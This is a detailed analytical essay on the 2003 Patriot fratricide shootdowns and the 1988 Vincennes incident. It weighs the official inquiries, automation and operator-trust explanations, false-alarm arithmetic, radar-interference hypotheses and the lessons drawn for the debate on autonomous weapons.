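Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings on the death of Lieutenant White. According to Ricks, a first Patriot battery mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports reinforced one another, and operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

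Agreement between two batteries is good evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each battery mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile. With independent errors, both would mistake the same flight only once in 100 million flights. But these batteries were of the same type, covered the same airspace and reported to the same command centre. Whatever caused an error in one could easily cause the same error in the other, and the second report would then add very little. Something similar had happened aboard the Vincennes, where several people seemed to confirm a descent that one petty officer had reported.

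The accounts differ slightly on whether the command centre ordered the shot. Ricks wrote that it ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the part of Central Command's summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles left the launchers. This wording is consistent with Hawley's account, in which the officer at the centre meant only to get the launchers ready and the automatic mode fired the missiles. Central Command added that soldiers had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but it did not explain which procedures, or why anyone had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. It disciplined nobody, although Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order.

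The most detailed description of the screens comes from unnamed Army sources. Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue* that the display at Echo Battery, which fired, showed a symbol for a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The symbol also indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it didn't resemble the false tracks the crew had seen before. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area, so the crew had reason to expect a missile.

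Operators did have one useful check: they could press a tab on the display to see whether a track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the Patriots were leaving the launchers before anyone could read the data. None of the published findings gives the exact time available. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* explains that a crew had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets. Much of any such interval would have passed by the time the command centre gave its order.

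A few moments later, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, faced almost the same problem when its screen changed the symbol for the other F/A-18 from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha was farther back and had more time. According to Riggs, its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the second aircraft survived. The next day, Echo's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held fire.

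If these reports are accurate, they are among the best evidence on the operator-trust prediction, both for and against it. Echo's crew acted on a wrong display when they could have seen contrary evidence by pressing one button. Alpha's crew, with the same equipment and apparently the same training, looked at that evidence and corrected the machine. The difference seems to have been that Alpha's crew had more time, and Borning had feared that time would run short. Echo's restraint the next day suggests that one disaster was enough to end its crew's habit of trusting the machine, at least for a while.

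Some of these details may be unreliable. Riggs knew the battalion well, but he had left Echo Battery before the shootdown. His article says in one place that the Tornado appeared on the radar as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile, while both governments said it appeared as an anti-radiation missile. He also reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working on the night White died, which would make it nearly impossible to reconstruct the engagement as analysts reconstructed the last minutes of Flight 655.

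### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board set up a task force that met from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. The Pentagon classified the full report and released a summary with only about three pages of findings. The task force wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of failure. The three shortfalls it identified are therefore weaknesses it saw across the whole war, and the summary doesn't match them to particular shots.

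The first shortfall was Mode IV, which "performed very poorly". Exercises had already shown this, and the task force said it was puzzled that nobody had found the determination to fix it. It wanted Mode IV repaired, and it also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft so that a pilot's life would not depend on a radio reply. The Tornado shootdown fits this shortfall very well. Central Command gave no reason for the Hornet's misidentification, so the public record doesn't show whether a better transponder would have saved White.

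The second shortfall was that the air defences did not share a common picture of the sky. The task force thought that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were a long way from routinely exchanging data and matching up their tracks, although people tended to assume they did. It thought a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in 2003 contained the same complaint, with the advice that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive connected the word "autonomous" with advice to run the systems manually, but the RAF board used it for a battery operating apart from its headquarters, whether a person or a machine made the decision to fire.

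Isolation explains much of the Tornado shootdown, because the battery that fired lacked information that others had about the airspace. It explains less of the Hornet shootdown, in which the batteries and the command centre were in contact and that contact spread the mistake. A link to another Patriot battery helped to confirm the error. A link to an AWACS aircraft that was following White's flight might have corrected it by bringing in a different kind of evidence.

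The third shortfall was Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software", which the task force called a poor match for the conditions of the war. The protocol was largely automatic, and the people who were supposed to supervise it had been "trained to trust the system's software". The task force thought this design would be needed under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles and allowed to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews still had to recognise the many friendly aircraft overhead to avoid firing on them. In its briefing, the Army conceded that some of those skills had atrophied because it had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

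The task force's finding came closer than any other official inquiry's to endorsing the critics of the 1980s, and it covers all three of their predictions to some degree. But it puts software, displays and doctrine in a single list, and the summary doesn't show how much each contributed. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), John Pike, who runs a defence research website, called the unclassified material "pretty vague".

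The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. After the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral Fogarty had suggested automating a range setting that a sailor had to adjust by hand. These opposite recommendations are reasonable, since people had mislabelled the airliner and a computer had mislabelled the Tornado.

According to Trench Art, commanders had already barred crews during the war from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, and had told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the U.S. Army listed further improvements, including satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that was better at classifying and matching tracks. The Army didn't say there that the old software had caused the deaths,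 but the upgrade suggests that classification had not worked well.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot also did what the Army had sent it to do. The task force counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting, and batteries engaged all nine. The Army claimed all nine engagements as successes. The task force called eight of them successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

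Some scepticism is natural, because the Army made similar claims in 1991 and later withdrew many of them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Army had reduced its count of destroyed Scud warheads from 45 to 24, and that a congressional inquiry found good evidence for no more than four. The 2003 figures are more credible because the task force also used other sensors. The 2003 missiles were also relatively slow and didn't break up in flight as the Scuds had, which made them easier targets in that respect. Iraq fired at least 23 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, and most of the 14 that Patriot did not engage were out of range, were judged harmless, or went unengaged for reasons that were not officially explained.

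Any judgment of Patriot has to include those nine interceptions. According to Riggs, the first missile Patriot intercepted was heading for an area with about 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A system less ready to fire might have avoided killing three airmen but let a warhead through.

The difficulty was that real missiles were so rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the task force considered, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each threatening missile. Under such conditions even a very accurate system will produce a high proportion of false alarms. Let N be the number of friendly flights, f the chance that the system mistakes a flight for a missile, and M the number of real missiles, all of which it detects. The share of alarms that are really friendly aircraft is then

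N × f / (N × f + M).

If the system were wrong about one flight in 10,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would raise about four false alarms (41,000 / 10,000 = 4.1) alongside nine real ones. About 31% of the missile symbols (4.1 / 13.1) would then be friendly aircraft, even though the system had handled 99.99% of flights correctly. Other error rates give the following results.

| Flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are friendly aircraft |
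|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row covers only the two aircraft that Patriot shot down. It leaves out every false alarm that didn't end in a launch, such as the one Alpha Battery caught, so the true rate of false alarms was higher. The task force pointed out that the roughly 60 fire units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, four false alarms would mean one error in 500,000. Peacetime trials probably couldn't establish a rate that low.

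The same arithmetic shows why the automatic protocol made sense for a different war. If an enemy fired 900 missiles amid the same air traffic, four false alarms would be less than half a percent of the total, and a crew that trusted every symbol would nearly always be right. Even with identical software, a symbol would be stronger evidence of a missile in that war than in this one, but the crew couldn't tell the difference from the screen.

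The crews in Iraq also saw symbols for missiles that did not exist. Riggs reported hundreds of these false tracks, and CBS News cited an Army report that put them at various sites across the theatre. If there were 200, about 96% of missile symbols were false, not counting any misidentified aircraft. The computers usually corrected these errors themselves. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) noted that sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told each other about the anomalies. With so many false symbols and only two mistaken engagements, operators probably did not fire at whatever appeared. Riggs remembered them wondering whether their targets were real.

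Firing can be the right choice even when a high share of alarms are false. If 31% of alarms are aircraft with two people aboard, firing at every alarm kills about 0.6 friendly airmen per alarm. Holding fire lets a real missile through 69% of the time, so more people would die if each such missile killed even one person on average. The balance was very different for a captain facing a possible airliner with 290 people aboard. The Patriot figures support a quick check of a track's speed when there is time, but not a general reluctance to shoot at ballistic missiles.

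The Tornado needs a separate calculation because the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, while all nine real threats were ballistic missiles. The task force's summary lists no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft were in the air during the war to launch any. M was therefore apparently zero for the anti-radiation missile symbol, so every such alarm would have been false, however small the error rate. The crew in the control station could not have known this for certain, but the people who chose the classification criteria and wrote the self-defence rules could have made a fair estimate before the war.

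## Competing explanations of the Patriot shootdowns

The official inquiries listed causes of the Patriot shootdowns but didn't say which mattered most. Hawley, the Army's engineering psychologist, thought the main problem was that the Army had automated Patriot without working out what its crews would still have to do, and had then drilled them to trust the system. Other experts blamed the identification equipment, the radars, the software, the rules for opening fire or the inexperience of the soldiers. Most of these explanations fit one incident much better than the others.

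### Hawley's account

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes how his team spent most of that summer and autumn looking for an answer. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, Texas, and watched crews train. Vane wanted to know how his branch had got into a situation in which the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than have the shots themselves analysed again. Hawley therefore looked at 25 years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and he writes little about what anyone did in the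 last seconds. Vane's question also assumed that the shootdowns were almost inevitable, which somebody who blames a dead transponder would dispute.

One explanation begins with "undisciplined automation," in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the remainder to people. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains why people may do the remainder badly. It consists of tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate, so it may not form a coherent job. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators who take no part in routine decisions also have trouble learning how the system works, which they need to know in order to step in. Patriot's designers paid little attention to which tasks would remain, whether crews could perform them, or how far a crew would correct the computer's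 errors.

The Army then taught crews to fight air battles by drill, much as it taught them to pack up and move a battery. According to Hawley and colleagues, trainees learned facts about air defence in the classroom and button sequences in the simulator, but had little practice in deciding how to respond to a situation. The Army's own board, which Hawley quotes, thought Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at battery and battalion level. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the training did not cover this, and crews learned to trust the system without question.

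Hawley and the critics of the 1980s give different reasons why crews trust the machine. Borning expected fear and lack of time to make officers believe a warning. In Hawley's account, the Army had taught its crews to believe the machine long before they were afraid. If Hawley is right, better-trained crews should make fewer mistakes with the same equipment. The evidence from 2003 doesn't quite fit this prediction. Alpha Battery's crew checked the data and held their fire, but they had apparently had the same training as Echo's crew and more time.

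Accounts differ on how much time the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, while the British board gave about a minute. An expert might use a minute to query the track, but in ten seconds even an expert could do little except follow the machine or refuse to, so the rules and the software would matter more than training.

Hawley has also changed his description of Patriot's less automated mode. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, compared the keystrokes that semi-automatic mode required to the log entries designers once demanded from operators to keep them attentive, since people can do both without thinking. In 2017 he wrote that semi-automatic Patriot kept the operator firmly in the loop. If the 1994 view is right, the dispute over which mode the crews were using in 2003 matters less than it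 seems, because a crew could launch a missile by hand and still add nothing to the computer's decision.

Hawley's best evidence is that he had warned the Army. In 1992 he wrote a paper on automated air defence and argued its case to the people who developed Patriot and its training. A senior warrant officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns later told Hawley that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The version published in 2005 discusses the shootdowns, so it can't show how much the original predicted. The 1994 research note is better evidence because it appeared nine years before the war. It warned that operators of automated air defences would lose track of the situation, lose their skills through disuse and step in too late, and that the armed forces were still training people as if the equipment were manual.

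That is a prediction about this specific class of weapon, which Parnas, Smith and Borning never made. However, it was about crews, and the crews' mistakes in 2003 depended on an earlier error by the computer. Hawley also concedes that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make but are very weak at predicting how many or when. This makes it hard to distinguish an accident that was "waiting to happen" from an unlikely one that happened.

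### What the Army changed

Hawley's team recommended giving crews effective control over engagements and making them expert enough to use it. The Army did more about control than about expertise. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced a precaution adopted after the loss of the Tornado, which was to keep launchers on standby so that the automatic mode could not fire. That precaution had not prevented the loss of the Hornet.

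The Army also tried out a fire coordination center in the battalion's command post, having accepted that two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement alone. Hawley likened it to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. More people and more information give a unit more chances to catch a mistake, but the crew in the Vincennes's combat information center did not correct a false report that the airliner was descending.

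In 2006 the Army tested new software that was supposed to fix many of the problems from the war. Hawley took part as an evaluator and found that fratricides like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had also fallen short of their training goals. These results are consistent with his theory but don't confirm it. As Hawley himself pointed out, when crews are poorly prepared, nobody can tell whether the software or the people failed.

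Hawley's team later worked with the Air Defense School on a different kind of training, in which experts coached members of an operational Patriot unit through repeated practice. He reported good results, though the article gives no error rates for either the new training or the old. Units could then acquire the training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught people to use it. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had the several years of experience needed to become competent. In 2017 he reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

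### How the explanations fit the three incidents

The table compares Hawley's explanation with the competing ones. The F-16 incident is the hardest case for all of them because only the pilot fired, not the Patriot.

| Explanation | Tornado | F-16 | Hornet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisciplined automation and drill | Partial: the crew trusted the computer but had little else to check | Weak | Good |
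| Failed or unanswered IFF | Good | Weak | Unknown |
| Missing communications | Good | Unknown | Weak: the units were in contact |
| False tracks from overlapping radars | Weak | Unknown | Good, if other Patriot radars caused the interference |
| Classification rules too broad | Good | Unknown | Possible |
| Loose rules of engagement | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Inexperienced crews | Partial | Weak | Partial |

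#### Identification and communications

Raytheon favored explanations outside its own product. A spokesman told MIT Technology Review by email that two of the main shortfalls, in identifying aircraft and in knowing what was in the sky, extended beyond Patriot. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the British board largely agreed in the case of the Tornado. A Mode IV reply would have prevented the launch, and a better link to headquarters would have made it less likely.

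IFF can't explain why the F-16's pilot fired, because it identifies aircraft and he needed to identify a radar. It may explain why the battery did not fire. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew were sheltering from mortar fire with the system on automatic, and the software "apparently" recognised the F-16 as friendly from its IFF signal. If this is true, the computer identified the aircraft correctly without supervision. But this account is hard to reconcile with other reports that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

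Communications sometimes helped pilots. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, which quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, several crews had to call the AWACS radar aircraft frantically to get a Patriot to break its lock. They also manoeuvred hard and released chaff, material that confuses radar. So pilots could reach a battery through a controller, but it was slow.

#### Ghosts from overlapping radars

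In April 2003, Postol told the Los Angeles Times that he suspected Patriot was misinterpreting IFF signals. In a later set of slides, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he proposed instead that the batteries' radars had created false missiles for one another.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a second radar of the same type is operating nearby in the same mode, its pulse also bounces off the aircraft, and the first radar may take it for a late echo of its own. Let Δt be the delay between the two radars' pulses, ΔR the extra distance the second pulse travels to reach the aircraft, and c the speed of light. The first radar then sees a ghost target behind the aircraft, at an additional distance of

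(c × Δt + ΔR) / 2.

In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Radio waves travel 30 km in that time, so the ghost appears 15 km behind the aircraft. Because it lies on the same line of sight, it also appears higher. An aircraft 20 km from the radar at an altitude of 8 km would produce a ghost 35 km away at 14 km (8 × 35/20). If the aircraft flew level until it was 30 km away, the ghost would be 45 km away at 12 km (8 × 45/30). The ghost of an aircraft in level flight could therefore appear to descend. Postol calculated that, for the right positions and speeds, the ghost's path would resemble that of an Al Samoud or Al Fatah, short-range missiles in Iraq's arsenal.

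The geometry also limits the hypothesis. If the delay is constant, an aircraft flying level towards the radar produces a ghost that climbs. For the ghost to resemble a missile falling towards the battery that detects it, its extra distance must shrink quickly as the aircraft approaches, which happens only with some arrangements of the radars. Postol claimed that ghosts could look like ballistic missiles at certain altitudes and with certain distances between radars, but he didn't show that the batteries near Karbala met those conditions on 2 April.

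Two other accounts make the idea more plausible. John Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned or trained to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. Riggs, the television reporter who travelled with a battery, described two kinds of false missile in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Some corresponded to nothing in the sky, which ghosts would explain, and others were American aircraft that the computer had misidentified.

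Hawley's later account of the Hornet also fits this explanation. In 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, though he did not say that it came from other Patriot radars. In 2007 he had written only that the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The difference matters because tighter criteria might have saved White if the computer misclassified a real aircraft, but if it was following a false track, the classification software may have worked correctly on bad data.

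Postol saw a second fault in the missiles, because two of them made large course corrections to reach the friendly aircraft. Hawley explained the Hornet shootdown without assuming a malfunction. The newer PAC-3 missile, the type that killed White, switches on its own seeker near the expected target, so it could have picked up his aircraft even though the battery had aimed at a false track.

The Tornado shootdown can be explained without the ghost hypothesis. The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the target when the aircraft changed its flight path, so the computer must have been following the real aircraft. But if Postol is right about the Hornet, that shootdown is a very good example of the failure predicted for untested conditions. Each radar would have worked as designed, and the error would have come from a combination the Army had not prepared for.

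#### Coyle on the software and the rules

Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing during the Clinton administration, suspected the software. In the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, he questioned whether the software could properly use the radar's data to tell an aircraft from a missile. The British board's finding that the classification criteria were too broad supports his suspicion in the Tornado case.

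Coyle's more provocative criticism was about the rules of engagement. Speaking to the Los Angeles Times, he asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when the coalition controlled the skies and almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. The crews could reply that they thought they were shooting at missiles, but Coyle said that if Patriot couldn't distinguish a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules.

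This is convincing for the Tornado. Iraq had no aircraft in the air to launch an anti-radiation missile, so a rule against firing at that symbol without outside confirmation would have added very little risk. It is less convincing for the Hornet. An enemy that has lost control of the air can still launch ballistic missiles from the ground, so a rule strict enough to save White would also have delayed shots at real missiles.

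The Air Force imposed such a rule after White's death. According to Hawley, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Patriot launched no more missiles in that war, and so killed no more friendly airmen. But there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands, so Hawley thought the rule had effectively taken Patriot out of the fight. The rule did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to intercept. The episode shows that rules can prevent fratricide without changing software or training. It also shows why commanders had been reluctant to impose them.

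Coyle was more lenient towards the F-16's pilot, who he said "did the right thing". Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot had fired on an ambiguous warning in what he thought was self-defence. Coyle could defend treating them differently, because Iraq still had surface-to-air missiles that a pilot had good reason to fear.

#### Inexperienced soldiers

The Register (2004) reported that the British board blamed "inexperienced US troops" who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. The board itself described the crew as fully trained, but criticised what the training had covered. Both descriptions could be right, since a soldier can complete every required course and still have little experience. Hawley makes a similar criticism, but blames the courses and the Army's staffing rather than the soldiers.

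Inexperience may explain why the officer at the battalion command centre did not realise, or did not remember, that readying the launchers would fire them. But an experienced officer could also forget this in a hurry, and a clearer control would have protected both from the mistake. Inexperience by itself doesn't explain why the computers presented false missiles, why Alpha Battery recognised a false missile as false, or why Echo's commanders held their fire the day after killing White.

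### The cases in the debate on autonomous weapons

Reports soon described the Patriot findings in terms of autonomy. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", but SpaceNews wrote that the batteries had been "given too much autonomy". This wording made the shootdowns an obvious precedent once governments and researchers began to argue about weapons that choose their own targets.

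Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, helped make Patriot a standard example of automation bias. Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 paper and presented the shootdowns as a lesson for the Pentagon's plans to combine people with artificial intelligence. He called their causes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined both Patriot and the Vincennes in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence. They argued that decades of automation had already reduced the operator's role in such weapons, so having a person at the controls does not guarantee meaningful control.

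The Vincennes fits this debate less well. Its crew made a deadly mistake while the computer had the right data, so an advocate of automation could cite the case as readily as a critic could. Kahn and colleagues present this human error as a counterpart to Patriot and conclude that organisations need to train people against both kinds of error.

In 2022 the journalist Kelsey Atherton described the Tornado shootdown in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Atherton lists the "autonomous operation" of Patriot batteries among the causes the British board identified. The board used the phrase for a battery operating apart from its headquarters, with only a relayed radio link, but readers of an essay about artificial intelligence will naturally take it to mean that the machine was acting alone. Atherton also writes that automation was probably sufficient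 to cause the tragedy, which is hard to reconcile with the board's view that one IFF reply would have prevented it.

Its account of the Hornet comes from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without independently examining the evidence. Hawley describes an officer who did not yet intend to approve anything and did not understand what his order would make the machine do, which is a different failing from trusting it too readily. Central Command's finding that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status is easier to reconcile with Hawley's version. If he is right, a case that writers often cite as an example of automation bias was at least partly caused by a confusing control.

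Brookings also describes a rule in the Army's current manual that looks like a direct response to the shootdowns. To reduce the risk of fratricide, crews must engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, but they usually engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The rule for aircraft would not have saved the Hornet or the Tornado in 2003, because it applies only after the computer has correctly recognised an aircraft, and the computers had labelled the Hornet a ballistic missile and the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

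The essay also includes a proposal from Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report, that automated weapons should wait for better information before firing, even at greater risk to themselves. The F-16 incident gives this some support, since the pilot's missile wrecked a radar but hurt nobody. But a similar strike could hurt a crew near the radar, and a battery that waits may fail to protect the troops behind it.

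#### Who cites the warnings of the 1980s

The people who did most to explain the Patriot shootdowns seldom mention the computing critics. Hawley's papers of 1994, 2005, 2007 and 2017 do not cite Parnas, Smith, Borning or CPSR, and neither does the Brookings essay, which relies on Hawley, Lewis and a researcher at the United Nations. Hawley draws on psychologists and engineers who studied pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial plants. He cites Bainbridge repeatedly and borrows Perrow's term "normal accident".

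This weakens the claim that critics saw the warnings confirmed. Some did make the connection in 1988, when contributors to RISKS discussed the Vincennes within days of the shootdown. But much of the later case against Patriot's automation came from researchers who reached similar conclusions in other ways. Their agreement is still some evidence for the warnings. Hawley's work on Patriot itself led him to identify "brittleness", a machine's inability to handle unusual or ambiguous situations, which is close to what Smith and Borning had said about software in general. The agreement is not entirely independent, though, because Borning, like Hawley, had used Perrow's theory. Hawley also did not share Parnas's main concern, that nobody could ever know whether a large untested program would work.

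Hawley reviewed some 20 years of reports by Army specialists on how well people could operate Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes, although writers on human factors had discussed the case widely. It is unclear how much the specialists would have learned from it, because its most obvious lesson was that crews should look at what the computer shows them, while Patriot's crews needed to learn when not to believe it.

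#### Better automation as a remedy

Hawley wants to keep automation in air defence. Hawley and colleagues thought modern air defence too complex and demanding to manage without automated support. A mass missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot, and Hawley also considers it an error to distrust a machine that is right.

Better automation alone might have prevented the Tornado shootdown. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile would have protected the aircraft even with the same crew, training and radio links. So would a cockpit warning that the transponder had lost power. Neither remedy requires people to stay vigilant for hours or overrule a computer in seconds, both of which Hawley says people do badly.

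For years, Patriot's developers had pursued artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that did not answer IFF queries. Hawley objected that these projects left the basic problem unsolved, because the computer and crew together were still not reliable enough at identifying what they tracked. That is a fair criticism of what the developers had achieved by 2003, but it doesn't show that the approach can't work. If the computer made a tenth as many mistakes, its operators would need to correct it a tenth as often, although they might then be even less ready to do so.

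In 1994 Hawley considered a compromise called flexible automation, in which operators decide from moment to moment how much to leave to the computer. He thought it was worth studying but would not solve the problem. In one simulated air defence task, an expert system gave operators more time for the most urgent tracks, but they handled less critical ones worse than they did without it. He also repeated a warning that people can easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. By his later account, this may have happened at the battalion command centre on 2 April 2003.

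## What trials and exercises had covered before each incident

Whether Aegis and Patriot support the prediction that military computers would fail under untested conditions depends on what the Navy and the Army had tested beforehand and what they did with the results. A fault that appeared repeatedly in exercises and remained in service doesn't support the prediction, because testing had already exposed it.

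### Drones off Puerto Rico

In its report on fiscal 1983 testing, the U.S. Department of Defense distinguishes development tests, which mainly check a weapon's engineering, from operational tests, which assess whether it is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. One director oversaw both until November 1983, when the Pentagon complied with a new law by setting up a separate office for operational testing. The first Aegis cruiser, the Ticonderoga, had joined the fleet that January.

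In April 1984 the Navy spent eight days and $30 million testing the Ticonderoga's Aegis system off Puerto Rico. The ship's missiles destroyed 10 of 11 target drones. At one point four drones attacked together, two flying at the Ticonderoga and two at imaginary ships it had to protect, a battleship 17 miles away and an oiler nine miles away. One of the four, launched from 70,000 feet, escaped detection and got through.

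Ten out of 11 is a good score, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 59% to nearly 100%.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had already urged the defense secretary, in *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983), to closely monitor a Navy proposal to modify an existing target "to fully test Aegis". This implies that the Navy's targets could not yet do so. The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 1985 that the department had complied, but that doesn't show whether a better target was ready for the trial off Puerto Rico.

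A more demanding drone would have simulated a Soviet missile better, but the ship would still have been supposed to shoot it down. A crew that fires at everything would get a perfect score in a trial that counts only attackers hit and missed. The Navy's design goals for Aegis were fast reaction, high firepower, resistance to jamming and clutter, high availability and wide coverage, and did not include sparing harmless aircraft.

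This made sense for the war the Navy expected. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Navy had designed Aegis to fight the Soviet Union in the open ocean as part of a large carrier group, and had never meant it to operate alone in a closed sea. A carrier's fighters can fly out and look at an unknown aircraft, which Representative Denny Smith, a former Air Force pilot and frequent critic of Aegis, thought was the only certain way to identify one. Fogarty also called visual identification the only positive means of telling a friendly or commercial aircraft from a hostile one, but found that the United States had too few aircraft in the Gulf to do it continuously.

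The Vincennes lacked a pilot in the air who could make a visual check, and the Pentagon knew this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, Senate majority leader Robert Byrd asked the Pentagon after the shootdown to consider more air patrols over the Gulf. Senior officials decided against it, and one said they did not think it cost effective to keep planes up around the clock.

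The Navy was much better at dealing with faults in the equipment itself. According to Defense Media Network, software patches quickly solved the Ticonderoga's early problems, whereas nearly any change to an earlier missile system had meant new hardware and a lot of rewiring. Firing practice also continued. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Plans Missile-Firing Maneuvers Off Puerto Rico* reported that the Ticonderoga and a second Aegis cruiser, the Yorktown, were due to lead 18 surface ships in manoeuvres there in April 1985 that included shooting at drones.

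Shortly before the shootdown, the Vincennes's radar was slightly degraded for at least 16 days, until sailors repaired it on 6 June 1988 with a part flown out to the ship. Fogarty's analysts found that the radar was working exceptionally well on the day of the shootdown, though news of the earlier fault had looked damaging when it came out that July.

### How the Vincennes's crew had trained

The U.S. Department of Defense's inquiry report lists the Vincennes's exercises. In February 1988 the crew rehearsed escorting tankers in the Gulf and defending the ship against Silkworms (Iran's shore-based anti-ship missiles), terrorist aircraft, small boats and swimmers. In April they were in the middle of a fleet exercise when the Navy ordered them to the Gulf early. They sailed five days later and missed two more exercises, held in California and Hawaii, that a ship bound for Middle East duty would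 normally have completed.

The Vincennes crew caught up on some of this training in the Philippines. Over four days in May they fired two missiles successfully, practised against patrol boats and defended the ship against a mock air strike. A reconstruction the day after the mock strike, which took place on 9 May, showed that the ship had to pick out the attacking aircraft from many others, including the normal air traffic around a large American air base. The crew had therefore practised amid civilian or at least uninvolved aircraft less than two months before the ship shot down an airliner.

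In *Explanation for Iranian Jet Tragedy*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, Clark argued that this kind of experience made the Navy's explanation hard to believe. Clark wrote that anyone who switched on an Aegis radar near an American base would see dozens or hundreds of airliners. If airliners could look like hostile fighters, somebody must have noticed before, and Clark asked why nobody had fixed the problem. The question is fair, but it assumes that the radar made airliners look like fighters. People identified the aircraft as hostile, and they had much less reason to do so near an American base, where few aircraft would be attacking and nobody was firing at the ship.

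Fogarty recommended that the Navy "train to that environment". He suggested that in missile exercises some of the incoming drones should fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to others simulating an attack. Aircraft playing the enemy could also pose as airliners, and a crew would lose marks for hitting the wrong target. He also wanted a common set of identification rules for crowded skies, which the fleet apparently did not have. Yet he concluded that the Vincennes had been adequately trained for its mission, which is hard to reconcile with his recommendation that the Navy train for something it had been doing for a year.

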